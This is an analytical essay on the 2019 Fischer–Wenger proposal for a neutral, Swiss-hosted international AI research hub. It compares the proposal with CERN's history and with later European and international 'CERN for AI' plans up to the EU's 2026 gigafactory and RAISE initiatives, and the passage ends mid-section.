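# The Fischer–Wenger proposal for a neutral AI research hub, and the wider idea of a "CERN for AI"

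## CERN and the first calls for an AI equivalent, 2017–2020

In March 2019, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich proposed a neutral hub for AI, an international centre for basic research that Switzerland would host and that would be open in principle to every state. Switzerland already hosts the best-known laboratory of this general kind, CERN (the European Organization for Nuclear Research), where governments have pooled their money for particle physics since 1954. Fischer and Wenger's short version of the proposal, *A politically neutral hub for AI research* (Diplomatic Courier, 2019), does not mention CERN, but others had been calling for a "CERN for AI" since 2017.

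Fischer and Wenger presented their hub as science diplomacy. In *How to lobby for large international science projects* (2025), Rüland takes the usual definition of that term from a 2010 report by the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. That definition covers the use of scientific evidence in foreign policy, diplomacy that makes scientific cooperation possible, and scientific cooperation meant to improve relations between states. CERN needed diplomacy because no European country would pay for such a laboratory alone, and many of its founders also hoped it would bring former enemies together.

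### How CERN works

European physics was short of money and people after the Second World War. CERN's founders wanted to stop the loss of scientists to America and to give post-war Europe a force for unity, according to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*. The conference record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, lists the twelve founding states: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. West Germany and Italy were founding members with France and Britain less than a decade after the war, as was communist Yugoslavia.

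The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the treaty that sets CERN's rules, came into force in September 1954. It limits CERN to pure, fundamental research and closely related work. CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. However, member states may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

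A council of the member states runs the organisation. Each state has one vote and sends up to two delegates. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, in practice one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists, and the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. A simple majority settles ordinary business. The budget needs the support of two thirds of the states voting, and a major new programme needs two thirds of all members. The director-general and the staff may not take instructions from any government. The treaty refers to collaboration "among European States", and admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote of the existing members, so a hub open to all states would need a different admission rule.

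Contributions to CERN are based on national income averaged over three years, though the council can cap or adjust them. For 2026 the 25 member states owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total. Germany's share is 20.4%, Britain's 15.1%, France's 13.0% and Switzerland's 3.8%. Estonia pays 0.17% but has one vote, as Germany does. Equal votes would have been worth little to countries with no particle physicists, and in the 1950s some members could not form even one university group in nuclear physics. From the early 1960s CERN trained their researchers and lent them instruments, according to a historian's account in *CERN* (Shells and Pebbles, 2025). This helped the poorer members get more from their contributions and increased the number of people who could use CERN's machines.

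### What got CERN founded

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), Lew Kowarski, a physicist who led part of the early planning, traced CERN's founding to the aims of two groups. Physicists were looking for a way to get large equipment, and statesmen were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible. Nuclear physics was the obvious field for both, since governments were ready to spend money on the atom, but atomic energy also brought secrecy and national rivalry. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, the study of particles in accelerators, which shared the prestige of atomic research but was far enough from uranium fission to avoid its secrets.

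CERN's founders also kept the first step cheap. Pierre Auger, who ran natural sciences at UNESCO, chose expert consultants in a personal capacity instead of following the normal procedure of asking each government for an official representative. The consultants proposed a provisional body that would only draw up plans, with a budget of $200,000 to $250,000. Eleven governments signed the agreement in February 1952, and enough ratified it within three months, which Kowarski attributed to the small sum. By the spring of 1953, when the estimate for the laboratory itself had reached 130 million francs over seven years, about 70 people were already working on it.

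With the State Department's authorisation, the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi proposed the UNESCO resolution of June 1950 that called for regional research laboratories. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, the historian John Krige (2004) describes what the United States stood to gain. It wanted West Germany to recover as a barrier to communism, but within joint institutions that would limit its freedom to rearm. The Marshall Plan and the French plan to pool coal and steel served the same purpose. A shared laboratory with accelerators but no reactor would let German physics revive under those conditions. Europeans would also be doing open, basic research while the hydrogen bomb was drawing American physicists back to weapons work, and American visitors could learn informally how good Soviet science was.

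Herwig Schopper (2005), a former director-general of CERN, called Rabi's intervention a milestone in *Cern’s Early History Revisited* but held that it essentially summed up earlier European efforts. In reply, Krige (2005), in *CERN’s Early History Revisited*, agreed that many people had launched the laboratory. He wrote that his original article was meant to show Rabi's foreign policy agenda, not to hand out credit.

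These accounts fit together better than the exchange suggests. Physicists had the idea, and they did the planning. Foreign policy goes a long way towards explaining why West Germany was in and reactors were out. As Rüland notes, much of the writing on science diplomacy goes further and gives scientists a subordinate part in all such projects; her objection is that scientists are often the ones who put a project on the agenda. CERN bears her out on the agenda. On the money, the timing favours the states. Louis de Broglie had publicly proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, but the first pledges, about $10,000 from Italy, France and Belgium, followed only after Rabi's resolution. Timing is not proof, of course. Konrad Seifert, who has retold this history in support of a CERN for AI, thinks American defence interests were powerful but would not have been enough without the Italian physicist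 Edoardo Amaldi, who spent years persuading governments and colleagues. (Seifert labels the piece as near to propaganda, so it should not carry much weight.)

CERN's founders avoided military and industrial interests as far as they could, and choosing particle physics made this possible. That choice is hard to copy in AI, which has no area of research obviously free of such interests. By 2017 companies were already building products on basic AI research, and governments had begun to treat AI as a strategic asset.

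### Marcus's proposal of 2017

CLAIRE, a European research network, maintains a list of calls for an AI equivalent of CERN, titled *CERN for AI*. The first entry is the report of a United Nations summit on AI in June 2017. The second is a *New York Times* opinion piece of 29 July 2017, in which Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, argued that the field was stuck.

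Marcus's complaint, in the text that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, was partly technical. He argued that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was good at finding statistical patterns in data but had no model of how the world works. He wanted research that combined pattern-finding with such a model, and doubted that either kind of existing laboratory could do it.

Marcus's example was a machine that can really read. Such a machine has to parse sentences, connect their meaning with knowledge from elsewhere, and infer what the writer left unsaid. Each of these was a lifetime's work for a university lab, so universities were too small. Google and Facebook had the resources, but pressure for quarterly results steered them towards narrow problems such as placing advertisements, and Marcus thought they were unlikely to produce major breakthroughs. CERN was an alternative model, with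 thousands of scientists and billions of dollars devoted to tightly defined projects whose results were shared with the world. By comparison, OpenAI, the largest "open" effort at the time, had about 50 staff. Marcus proposed a similar international mission to teach machines to read, with AI as a public good.

Half of this argument has held up poorly. Company labs, including OpenAI, later built language models that read and summarise text far better than anything available in 2017, largely with the statistical methods that Marcus considered inadequate. Companies were willing to pay for very ambitious research once they could see a product in it. The worry about ownership has held up better, since the breakthroughs did come and private companies own most of them.

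Others took up the proposal within a year. Hill (2018), in *Why we need a CERN for AI*, repeated Marcus's diagnosis and also warned of an arms race in which states and companies guard their research as trade or military secrets. Hill argued that an international consortium would publish its work so that more countries could benefit. The article also quoted Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who complained that AI groups worked in isolation, each with its own methods, infrastructure and datasets. Slusallek wanted an open common platform, modelled on the Human Genome Project, that would also pass results to industry.

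### CLAIRE and ELLIS, 2018

That same year Slusallek helped write a more detailed and much more European plan. *A European Vision for AI*, by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE (since renamed CAIRNE). Marcus and Hill had wanted a shared effort for humanity, but Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek were concerned first that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and losing its researchers to them. They wanted European AI research to be among the best in the world, partly "to secure markets", and to cover every branch of AI and every part of Europe. They also wanted it to be "human-centred", meaning that AI should augment people's abilities and respect European values.

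CLAIRE was to have three layers. The broadest was a network of new and existing laboratories, which would agree on the fundamental questions and divide up the work. Some of these laboratories would become centres of excellence and serve as regional hubs. The third layer would be a new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub.

CLAIRE's short summary of the plan describes a Hub with a "Google-scale" data and computing centre, robotics laboratories, test sites for things like self-driving vehicles and automated experiments, and a store of datasets for researchers across Europe. Programmers, hardware specialists and other support staff would work there permanently, while scientists would come for limited periods, from the member laboratories or as invited guests, and take what they had learned home with them. The founders chose this arrangement so that the Hub would not recruit permanent professors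 away from the laboratories it was supposed to strengthen.

CLAIRE expected to need about ten times the funding of a FET Flagship, the European Union's largest type of research project at the time, for at least ten years. The money would come from the EU, national governments and industry. A Flagship cost about €1 billion over a decade, so CLAIRE would have needed something like €10 billion over ten years, or €1 billion a year, which is roughly what CERN's members pay annually.

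Hoos and colleagues acknowledged that their proposal only partly resembled CERN. They borrowed its division of labour, in which many laboratories settle the research questions together and a central facility supports them, and they wanted a brand as recognisable as CERN's. But AI had less need of a single experimental facility, so their structure would be more spread out. It would also work much more closely with industry. They proposed guidelines on the responsible use of AI, but no ban on military work like the one in CERN's treaty. Their proposal mainly kept CERN's scale and way of organising research, and largely dropped its political purpose of binding rival states together.

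A second group of researchers modelled their proposal on a different institution, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental organisation with laboratories in several countries. Their 2018 open letter, *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems* (ELLIS), proposed that ELLIS concentrate on machine learning and closely related fields and put its laboratories where the best academic groups already were. France and Germany could start it, and the signatories also wanted Switzerland, Britain and Israel to join. Each laboratory might need around €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years, with the host country paying for its own site.

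CLAIRE and ELLIS both feared a brain drain, but their staffing plans were nearly opposite. CLAIRE proposed a place for researchers to visit, while ELLIS wanted permanent posts with a career path up to the equivalent of full professor. ELLIS's founders believed that only outstanding people attract other outstanding people, and that Europe had too few jobs good enough to keep them. ELLIS would also have part-time fellows, who would spend at least a month a year at one of its institutes. Committees of researchers from other countries would choose the fellows, to keep national politics out of the selection.

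### One centre or a network, February 2020

The plans seemed compatible at first, and in 2018 Hoos and colleagues described an open letter on machine learning research, almost certainly the one from ELLIS, as well aligned with their own vision. But Rüland, who interviewed people involved, found that ELLIS had no interest in supporting CLAIRE's proposal because EU funds for AI were limited and the infrastructure was so expensive.

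The disagreement became public in February 2020, when the European Commission published a white paper on AI. The Commission wanted a "lighthouse centre" of research that would attract the best people in the field, arguing that no European centre was big enough to compete with the world's leading ones. By its figures, Europe invested €3.2 billion in AI research and innovation in 2016, compared with €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) reported how the two camps reacted.

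Holger Hoos of CLAIRE read the white paper as an endorsement. CLAIRE now had in mind an institute for up to 800 researchers, alongside the wider network, and Hoos argued that competing with a company like Google sometimes requires a critical mass of the right people in one place. Nuria Oliver, a board member of ELLIS, preferred a "network of excellence" with laboratories across the continent, which was the form ELLIS had settled on by then. Daniela Diaconu, ELLIS's scientific coordinator, added that people were putting so many different needs under the label of AI that no single organisation could meet them all.

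Rüland records that critics of the CERN label, including ELLIS members, also had a technical objection. Particle physicists need one enormous collider, but the computing power for AI research does not have to be in one place. This is a good argument against gathering researchers around a machine, since people can use a distant data centre over a network. It is a weaker argument against a shared data centre, because training a large model takes many chips working closely together. It also has little bearing on Hoos's main point, which was about people meeting. The critics also called the label misleading because the political conditions that made CERN possible in the 1950s no longer applied. Rüland finds some irony in this, since the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the model for ELLIS, had once been promoted as a sort of CERN for biology.

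Choosing a location could also be difficult, because member states might fear that a central hub in another country would undercut their own AI strategies. Hoos again proposed the visiting scheme, under which leading researchers would get large grants in return for spending part of their time at the hub, without having to move permanently. CERN's planners had also had to choose between countries in 1952, when the candidates were Copenhagen, Arnhem, Geneva and a site near Paris. They sent each the same questionnaire, compared the answers and decided by October. But none of the countries was prepared to build CERN's machine alone, whereas by 2020 many EU governments had AI programmes of their own to protect.

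## The Fischer–Wenger proposal for a neutral hub, 2019

Fischer and Wenger came from security policy, whereas most of the people behind the earlier calls were AI researchers who wanted better conditions for AI research. Wenger was professor of international and Swiss security policy at ETH Zurich and directed its Center for Security Studies (CSS), which combines research with policy advice, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*. Fischer was writing her doctorate there. She had previously worked with the UN's disarmament office and the NATO Defense College, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*, and was affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

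The centre published Fischer and Wenger's proposal in March 2019 in its CSS Policy Perspectives series. In the June version for Diplomatic Courier, they kept the diagnosis and the hub's four functions but cut nearly all of the institutional design, along with three references to CERN.

### From company labs to a "race to the bottom"

Fischer and Wenger (2019) began by describing who had the means to do AI research. Large technology companies, above all in the United States and China, had the computing power, the datasets and the money. They could also hire the leading researchers by offering high salaries and the freedom to work on interesting problems. Universities and smaller firms found it harder and harder to compete.

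Governments expected AI to shift the balance of economic and military power because it has both civilian and military uses. They wrote national strategies, paid for research and partnered with companies. They also tried to keep their AI resources at home by screening foreign investment and considering limits on exports, although experts disagreed about whether these measures work.

Fischer and Wenger argued that if companies and governments believe that whoever is first in a field will keep the lead, each has a reason to use AI systems before they are ready. The result could be a "race to the bottom" that ends in accidents and social harm. The belief is enough to start such a race, even if there is no first-mover advantage. In the Diplomatic Courier version, they added that machine learning systems still lacked robustness and could cause accidents their designers had not foreseen. Countries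 with little AI of their own might also come to depend on a few foreign companies for the technology and on other governments for decisions about it.

Much of this diagnosis has held up. In 2019, Fischer and Wenger could mention only deliberations about export limits. By 2023, Fischer was writing about American controls on China's semiconductor sector and the effort to get allies to join them, according to ETH Zurich's list of her publications, *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*.

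Fischer and Wenger's argument for the hub as a remedy is weaker than their diagnosis. They describe a race among companies and armed forces to put AI into use, but the hub would do basic research. It could reduce poorer countries' dependence fairly directly, by giving them access to knowledge and equipment. It is less clear how it would persuade a company or a defence ministry to delay using AI. Fischer and Wenger expected the hub to influence the race indirectly, through shared norms and by showing that AI need not be a zero-sum game. They also called it only "one element" of a global system for governing AI, so it would be unfair to judge it as a complete answer to the race.

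### The hub's four functions

The hub's first function was basic research, good enough to attract the best people in the world. Deep learning was behind many of the recent advances, but Fischer and Wenger wanted the hub to include other approaches and neighbouring fields such as neuroscience. Unlike Marcus, they did not give the hub a single mission.

The hub would also study the risks of AI, including technical safety and the transparency of algorithmic decisions. Fischer and Wenger wanted researchers from the humanities and social sciences to take part in this work. A third task was to help develop norms and best practices for the use of AI. The hub's researchers would advise the bodies that govern AI but would not make rules themselves. Their advice would make it harder for a few powerful actors to write the norms alone.

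The hub's fourth function was training. Master's and doctoral students would spend part of their studies there and take what they had learned to other organisations. CLAIRE's scheme for visiting scientists was similar, but it aimed to strengthen European laboratories, while Fischer and Wenger wanted the hub to serve the whole world. They suggested that its researchers could also develop applications for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and that some of this work could be done in project-based subsidiaries in other regions, with local experts and the groups concerned.

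There is a good case for combining these tasks in one institution. People who build AI systems often know where those systems fail, and advisers with no stake in a company may find it easier to win trust. But a laboratory that needs impressive results to attract the best researchers has some of the same reasons to hurry as a company. Fischer and Wenger did not discuss what should happen if the first function interfered with the second.

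### Membership, money and the link to the UN

Membership would be open in principle to all states, but Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start the hub. They thought it vital that these founders come from several regions, because other countries might otherwise see the hub as an attempt to make one region more competitive, and stay away. The European plans of 2018, CLAIRE and ELLIS, did aim to make Europe more competitive, and this is the clearest difference between them and the neutral hub.

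Members would pay according to their economic resources, as at CERN, and could also contribute in kind, which would make it easier for less wealthy states to join. In return, they would share infrastructure that none could provide alone and receive the hub's results as a "collective good".

It is unclear whether non-members would also get the results. Fischer and Wenger praised the openness of AI researchers, many of whom post their papers freely online, and wanted the hub to cultivate AI as a global good. If the hub published everything, a government could read its results without paying. The reasons to join would then be the infrastructure, the training places and a say in what the hub works on.

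Fischer and Wenger saw several ways to connect the hub with the United Nations and described one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Like the IAEA, the hub could be an autonomous scientific and technical organisation that has a cooperation agreement with the UN and reports regularly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. They borrowed only this legal arrangement and proposed nothing for AI comparable to the IAEA's inspections, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

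### The case for Switzerland

Fischer and Wenger's political case for Switzerland was that it could help bring in founders from other regions, because it hosts a seat of the UN and is outside the EU. They also pointed to its neutrality, stability and experience with negotiations that include companies and civil society as well as governments.

Fischer and Wenger also credited Switzerland with a historic effort to ensure that CERN does only civilian research, though they did not describe that effort. Swissinfo reports that CERN was placed in Switzerland to keep it neutral and internationally accessible. If that record reassures governments about a laboratory for another sensitive technology, it is probably Switzerland's most distinctive qualification, since several other countries are also stable and have good universities.

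Fischer and Wenger also cited Switzerland's start-ups, the global technology companies operating there, and its technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. They hoped the country's high standard of living would help the hub compete with Silicon Valley for researchers.

Fischer and Wenger were open about what Switzerland would gain. The hub would connect Swiss researchers, companies and administration more closely with each other and with the rest of the world. It would also give Switzerland, which depends on foreign trade, more influence over AI norms. This is not improper, but it means the neutral host would also be pursuing a national interest. Fischer and Wenger's own university, ETH Zurich, would be an obvious beneficiary.

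### Budget, compute and dangerous results

Fischer and Wenger wanted to outline one possible version of the hub and start a public debate, which may explain why they gave no budget or number of staff. By then, ELLIS had published a cost per laboratory, and CLAIRE had at least given its budget as a multiple of an existing EU programme's.

The missing figure for compute matters more. Fischer and Wenger themselves named computing power as one of the main causes of recent progress in AI and one of the reasons researchers went to companies. To attract the best people, a hub would therefore need a great deal of it. They wrote only that the shared infrastructure would exceed what individual members could provide, which is a modest target for a group of small states but would be an enormous one if the United States or China joined.

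Fischer and Wenger also did not explain how the hub would hold its members to peaceful use. A ban on military research inside the hub would not stop a government from passing a published method to its armed forces. CERN has less of this problem because particle physics is further from weapons. Serious enforcement in AI would require a way to find out what members do with the results, and a penalty for misuse, such as expulsion.

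Dangerous results would be even harder to handle. Suppose a team at the hub found a way to make AI systems much better at breaking into computers. If the hub shared the method as a collective good, every member government would have it. If the hub held it back, someone would have to decide which members to trust, and the hub would no longer look neutral to the others. CERN's treaty lets member states withhold information for their own security, but that doesn't cover a discovery that belongs to the laboratory. Fischer and Wenger included technical safety among the hub's research subjects but proposed no procedure for such cases. The problem grows with the number of members, and they wanted to admit every state.

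### Does science build bridges between rivals?

The proposal also relies on the claim that researchers cooperate because they want new knowledge, and that in doing so they form personal and institutional ties across political divides. Fischer and Wenger's main examples were CERN and the International Space Station, which they considered proven ways of helping states to cooperate.

CERN's founding supports only a limited version of this, since the United States was already drawing West Germany and its neighbours into common institutions.

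The space station is a better test, since the United States and Russia were rivals for much of its life. Eigner (2023), in *Potenzial und Paradox der Wissenschaftsdiplomatie*, an analysis from Wenger's own centre, describes how Russia threatened to leave by 2024 after other countries had excluded it from various joint projects, and later said it would stay until 2028. Cooperation with China hardly began. In 2011 the US Congress banned NASA from working with China or Chinese companies, citing human rights and security, and China has since completed its own space station. The project therefore failed to connect the United States and China, the two countries that Fischer and Wenger saw leading in AI.

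Eigner argues that states use science diplomacy both to solve common problems and to gain an advantage over one another, and that this tension cannot be resolved. Governments fund exchanges of researchers while also trying to stop knowledge from reaching competitors, which Eigner thinks public discussion often leaves out. Switzerland experienced this tension when the EU shut it out of Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research fund, after Switzerland broke off talks on a framework agreement in 2021. Two years earlier, Fischer and Wenger had counted Switzerland's position outside the EU as an advantage.

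Rivals may not accept the same facts. European states agreed to act on air pollution in 1979, when acid rain was a common worry, and their agreement limited emissions. A similar effort in East Asia failed in the 1990s because Chinese scientists refused to accept Japanese and South Korean studies identifying China as the region's main polluter. If the hub found that one member's AI systems were unsafe, that member could likewise reject the finding.

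More generally, Rüland (2023) reports the criticism that little empirical evidence supports the idea that scientific cooperation improves relations between states. The idea could still be right, since relations between states have many causes and the effect of a laboratory is hard to isolate. But Fischer and Wenger treated it as settled when it was not.

Attitudes to science diplomacy have also changed since 2019. In 2025 the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption*, which revised the 2010 report behind the usual definition of science diplomacy, included a warning that open collaboration was being exploited to strengthen some countries' militaries. In *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Turekian and Gluckman, two experienced science advisers, argued that science diplomacy loses its influence on policy when it is cut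 off from security and economic priorities. A neutral, civilian hub would be especially vulnerable to this loss of influence because it would deliberately keep its distance from security policy.

### CERN's break with Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested CERN itself. Russia was an observer at CERN and had a cooperation agreement with it dating from 1993. Russian institutes took part in all four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*.

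CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). It also halted exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, World Nuclear News reported in *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In June 2022 the council announced that it intended to end both countries' agreements when they expired in 2024, but would keep monitoring events in Ukraine. Fabiola Gianotti, then director-general, described this as "leaving the door ajar" in a statement quoted by the Associated Press.

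As the war went on, the experimental teams decided in spring 2023 to leave the names of Russian institutes off their publications. That December the council confirmed its decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

The break was partial. Russian scientists who worked for institutions in other countries could continue working with CERN. CERN also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN and Russia had cooperated for a long time before the break, and had signed a new agreement in 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

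The ties survived one serious crisis, but the member governments cut them during a larger one, even though the field has little direct military use. Governments already treat AI as a strategic resource, so they would probably have more reason to cut ties at an AI hub, and to do so sooner.

### How Fischer and Wenger could reply

Fischer and Wenger could answer that CERN is a European organisation, and that most of the governments on its council supported Ukraine. A hub with founders from several regions and a reporting link to the UN would be less likely to act for one side. This is a fair reply, but a council too divided to exclude anyone may also fail to agree on a budget, or on what to do with a dangerous discovery.

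They could also say that rivalry was their starting point, and that the hub needs only a coalition of willing states to begin. Eigner gives them some support, arguing that large scientific projects are still an effective form of science diplomacy because they allow states to do things too complex and expensive to do alone. Such projects can also keep research in a sensitive field scientific and under international observation. One of Eigner's examples is SESAME, a research facility in Jordan that opened in 2017 with both Israel and Iran among its members.

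If the United States and China stayed out, the members would still have shared equipment, safety research and a place to train people. Fischer and Wenger described the founding states as "likeminded", but a hub of like-minded states would not connect the rivals whose competition prompted the proposal. It would be closer to CLAIRE, with members from more continents, and could affect that competition only if outsiders adopted its norms and safety methods.

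Wenger does not appear to have returned to the proposal in print. *Artificial Intelligence, Forward‐Looking Governance and the Future of Security* (Wenger and Fischer, 2021) also discusses AI and Switzerland, but its subject is how scholars should study AI's connection with power and security, and its abstract does not mention a hub.

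## International and European plans since 2023, and the objections to them

Fischer and Wenger proposed a single hub for basic research, safety work, norms and training. From 2023, most new proposals for a CERN for AI had a narrower purpose. Some researchers wanted an international laboratory that would make advanced AI safe, while others wanted Europe to build its own advanced AI.

Specialists still knew of the neutral hub. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They list the hub under "international joint research" and note its four functions, like-minded founders and possible agreement with the UN. Its inclusion does not mean that any later plan drew on the hub proposal.

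The other proposals under that heading have little in common. Researchers at Stanford wanted an institute for the United States and its allies, and Kemp and colleagues wanted a UN research organisation. LAION, an open-source AI network, called for a publicly overseen computing centre with at least 100,000 top-grade chips. Maas and Villalobos found that most of the proposals they reviewed were vague about how the institution would work, so the neutral hub proposal was not unusual in lacking a budget.

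### Two laboratories for safety

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. Its researchers would work on making advanced AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. They would have plenty of compute and engineers, and AI companies would give them access to models for study under negotiated agreements.

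Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project and to admit others later. They also addressed why a state should pay if everyone gets the results, a question that Fischer and Wenger left open. The project would publish what it learned about safety, but members could own its other inventions jointly or license them cheaply.

The same paper describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which comes closer to the neutral hub's political purpose. It would develop or buy advanced AI and give a broad group of countries access to it. Ho and colleagues speculated that a neutral coalition with strong technology could calm a race between states, because falling behind would matter less. But they doubted that the coalition could share this technology widely without also spreading its dangerous uses, and thought it might have to exclude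 states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, which a hub open to every state could not do.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that MAGIC be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.) Member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than about 10^24 computing operations, and cloud companies would have to block larger training runs. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues (2024), in *CERN for AI*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about ten times that many operations, so the limit would have barred companies from training another GPT-4.

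MAGIC would be as closed as a nuclear weapons site. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff who broke their confidentiality agreements could go to prison. Managers would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, but Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb.

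MAGIC would also need a neutral site. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Fischer and Wenger made a similar case for Switzerland, but they wanted a place where scientists from anywhere could work, whereas MAGIC's host would guard a laboratory closed to most scientists.

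### A European laboratory for €35 billion

Juijn and colleagues wrote their 2024 report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had just proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. Juijn and colleagues thought Europe was good at regulating AI but had far too little compute to build it. The EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

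Their laboratory would run three to ten research programmes, each trying a different route to AI that people can trust. The researchers would work in a single hub, in a city likely to attract them. About 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips would go to one to five other sites with enough land and power. Most of the research would be open, but a more secure tier would hold dangerous models and sensitive work such as cyber defence.

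The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) set out the institutional design in more detail. Programme directors would have wide freedom to hire and spend, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. At least a quarter of the resources would go to foundational research. The founders would be EU and EEA countries together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower level, without votes or access to sensitive work.

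Government representatives would sit on the board. The Centre for Future Generations preferred this to "a politically neutral face", which it thought would invite backdoor influence. The laboratory is meant to make Europe richer and more secure, so it has little reason to look neutral. The Centre's remark was about the board, not the host country, but it is still very different from Fischer and Wenger's thinking.

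The price was €30–35 billion over three years. Juijn and colleagues reached €31.5 billion in their detailed estimate:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

The laboratory would cost €35 billion, or about €11.7 billion a year. That is roughly nine times the 1.23 billion Swiss francs (about €1.3 billion) that CERN's members owe for 2026. If Switzerland paid the same 3.8% share as at CERN, it would owe about €440 million a year, compared with about 47 million francs for CERN.

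Most of the difference is hardware. Without chips, connections and buildings, the estimate falls to about €2.3 billion a year, less than twice what CERN's members pay. But a laboratory that wanted to stay competitive would have to keep buying AI chips, because they fall behind within a few years, whereas physicists can use a collider for decades.

### What the Commission built instead

Von der Leyen took credit for the idea at a Paris summit in February 2025, according to Hoos and Irgens (2026), the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE). The Commission then planned very large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, and a scheme for AI in science called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe).

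The EU opened the call for seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Companies will pay part of the cost, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* expected the EU to control only the share of the compute bought with public money. Europe may therefore get the computers a CERN for AI would need without creating a laboratory to use them.

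*Intelligence artificielle* (2026), from the French regional news site Breizh-Info, gives RAISE a starting budget of €107 million and more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The starting budget is about a twelfth of what CERN's members pay in one year. The €3 billion is a target, and it probably covers EU spending on AI research in general.

On 15 October 2026 RAISE opened its "Hub", which EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise. The Hub is not a laboratory but gives access to resources elsewhere. At a summit in Dublin, the Commission also invited companies and foundations to pledge models, computing time, data and training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to do so.

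The Centre for Future Generations had wanted RAISE to become the research half of a CERN for AI, with a physical hub and enough independence from the Commission to pay competitive salaries. It has warned that without focus RAISE could end up "everything and nothing at once".

Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words". They attribute CERN's success to six features:

1. It rests on a treaty between states.
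2. It is independent of companies, individual countries and bodies like the Commission, and takes only public money.
3. Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its council.
4. Its funding is large and stable enough to last for decades.
5. It is concentrated in one place.
6. Researchers come from all over Europe for a time and then take what they have learned home.

The Commission's schemes do badly on this list. They come from EU programmes, not a treaty of their own, and companies contribute to both. The Commission runs RAISE itself, whereas CERN is governed by its council. The money for AI in science comes largely from research calls spread over the next few years. In November 2026 a group of European founders and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, was still asking for a dedicated AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to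 put AI in the next budget* (2026). The gigafactories will be in several places, and an online gateway doesn't give visiting researchers a physical place to work.

But few plans would meet the criteria on the list. CLAIRE's own 2018 proposal counted on money from industry. The think tank's laboratory would also take company money, and it would be based on EU law. The neutral hub fits the list better than either, at least on paper, since Fischer and Wenger wanted an autonomous organisation, funded by member states, where students would do part of their training.

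The Commission still has a reasonable case. It called its schemes only "akin to" a CERN for AI, and the gigafactories do pool resources, as von der Leyen had promised. RAISE also addresses a different problem from the one that worries CAIRNE. The Commission thinks that European scientists are too slow to take up AI and that their work suffers as a result. A chemist who wants to use AI needs a model, some computing time and someone to explain them, and a network can provide these much sooner than a new treaty organisation could. However, von der Leyen also wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI innovation, and neither scheme brings together the researchers needed for that.

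### Money, people and politics

Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviewed the arguments in 2024 and warned that a CERN for AI might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

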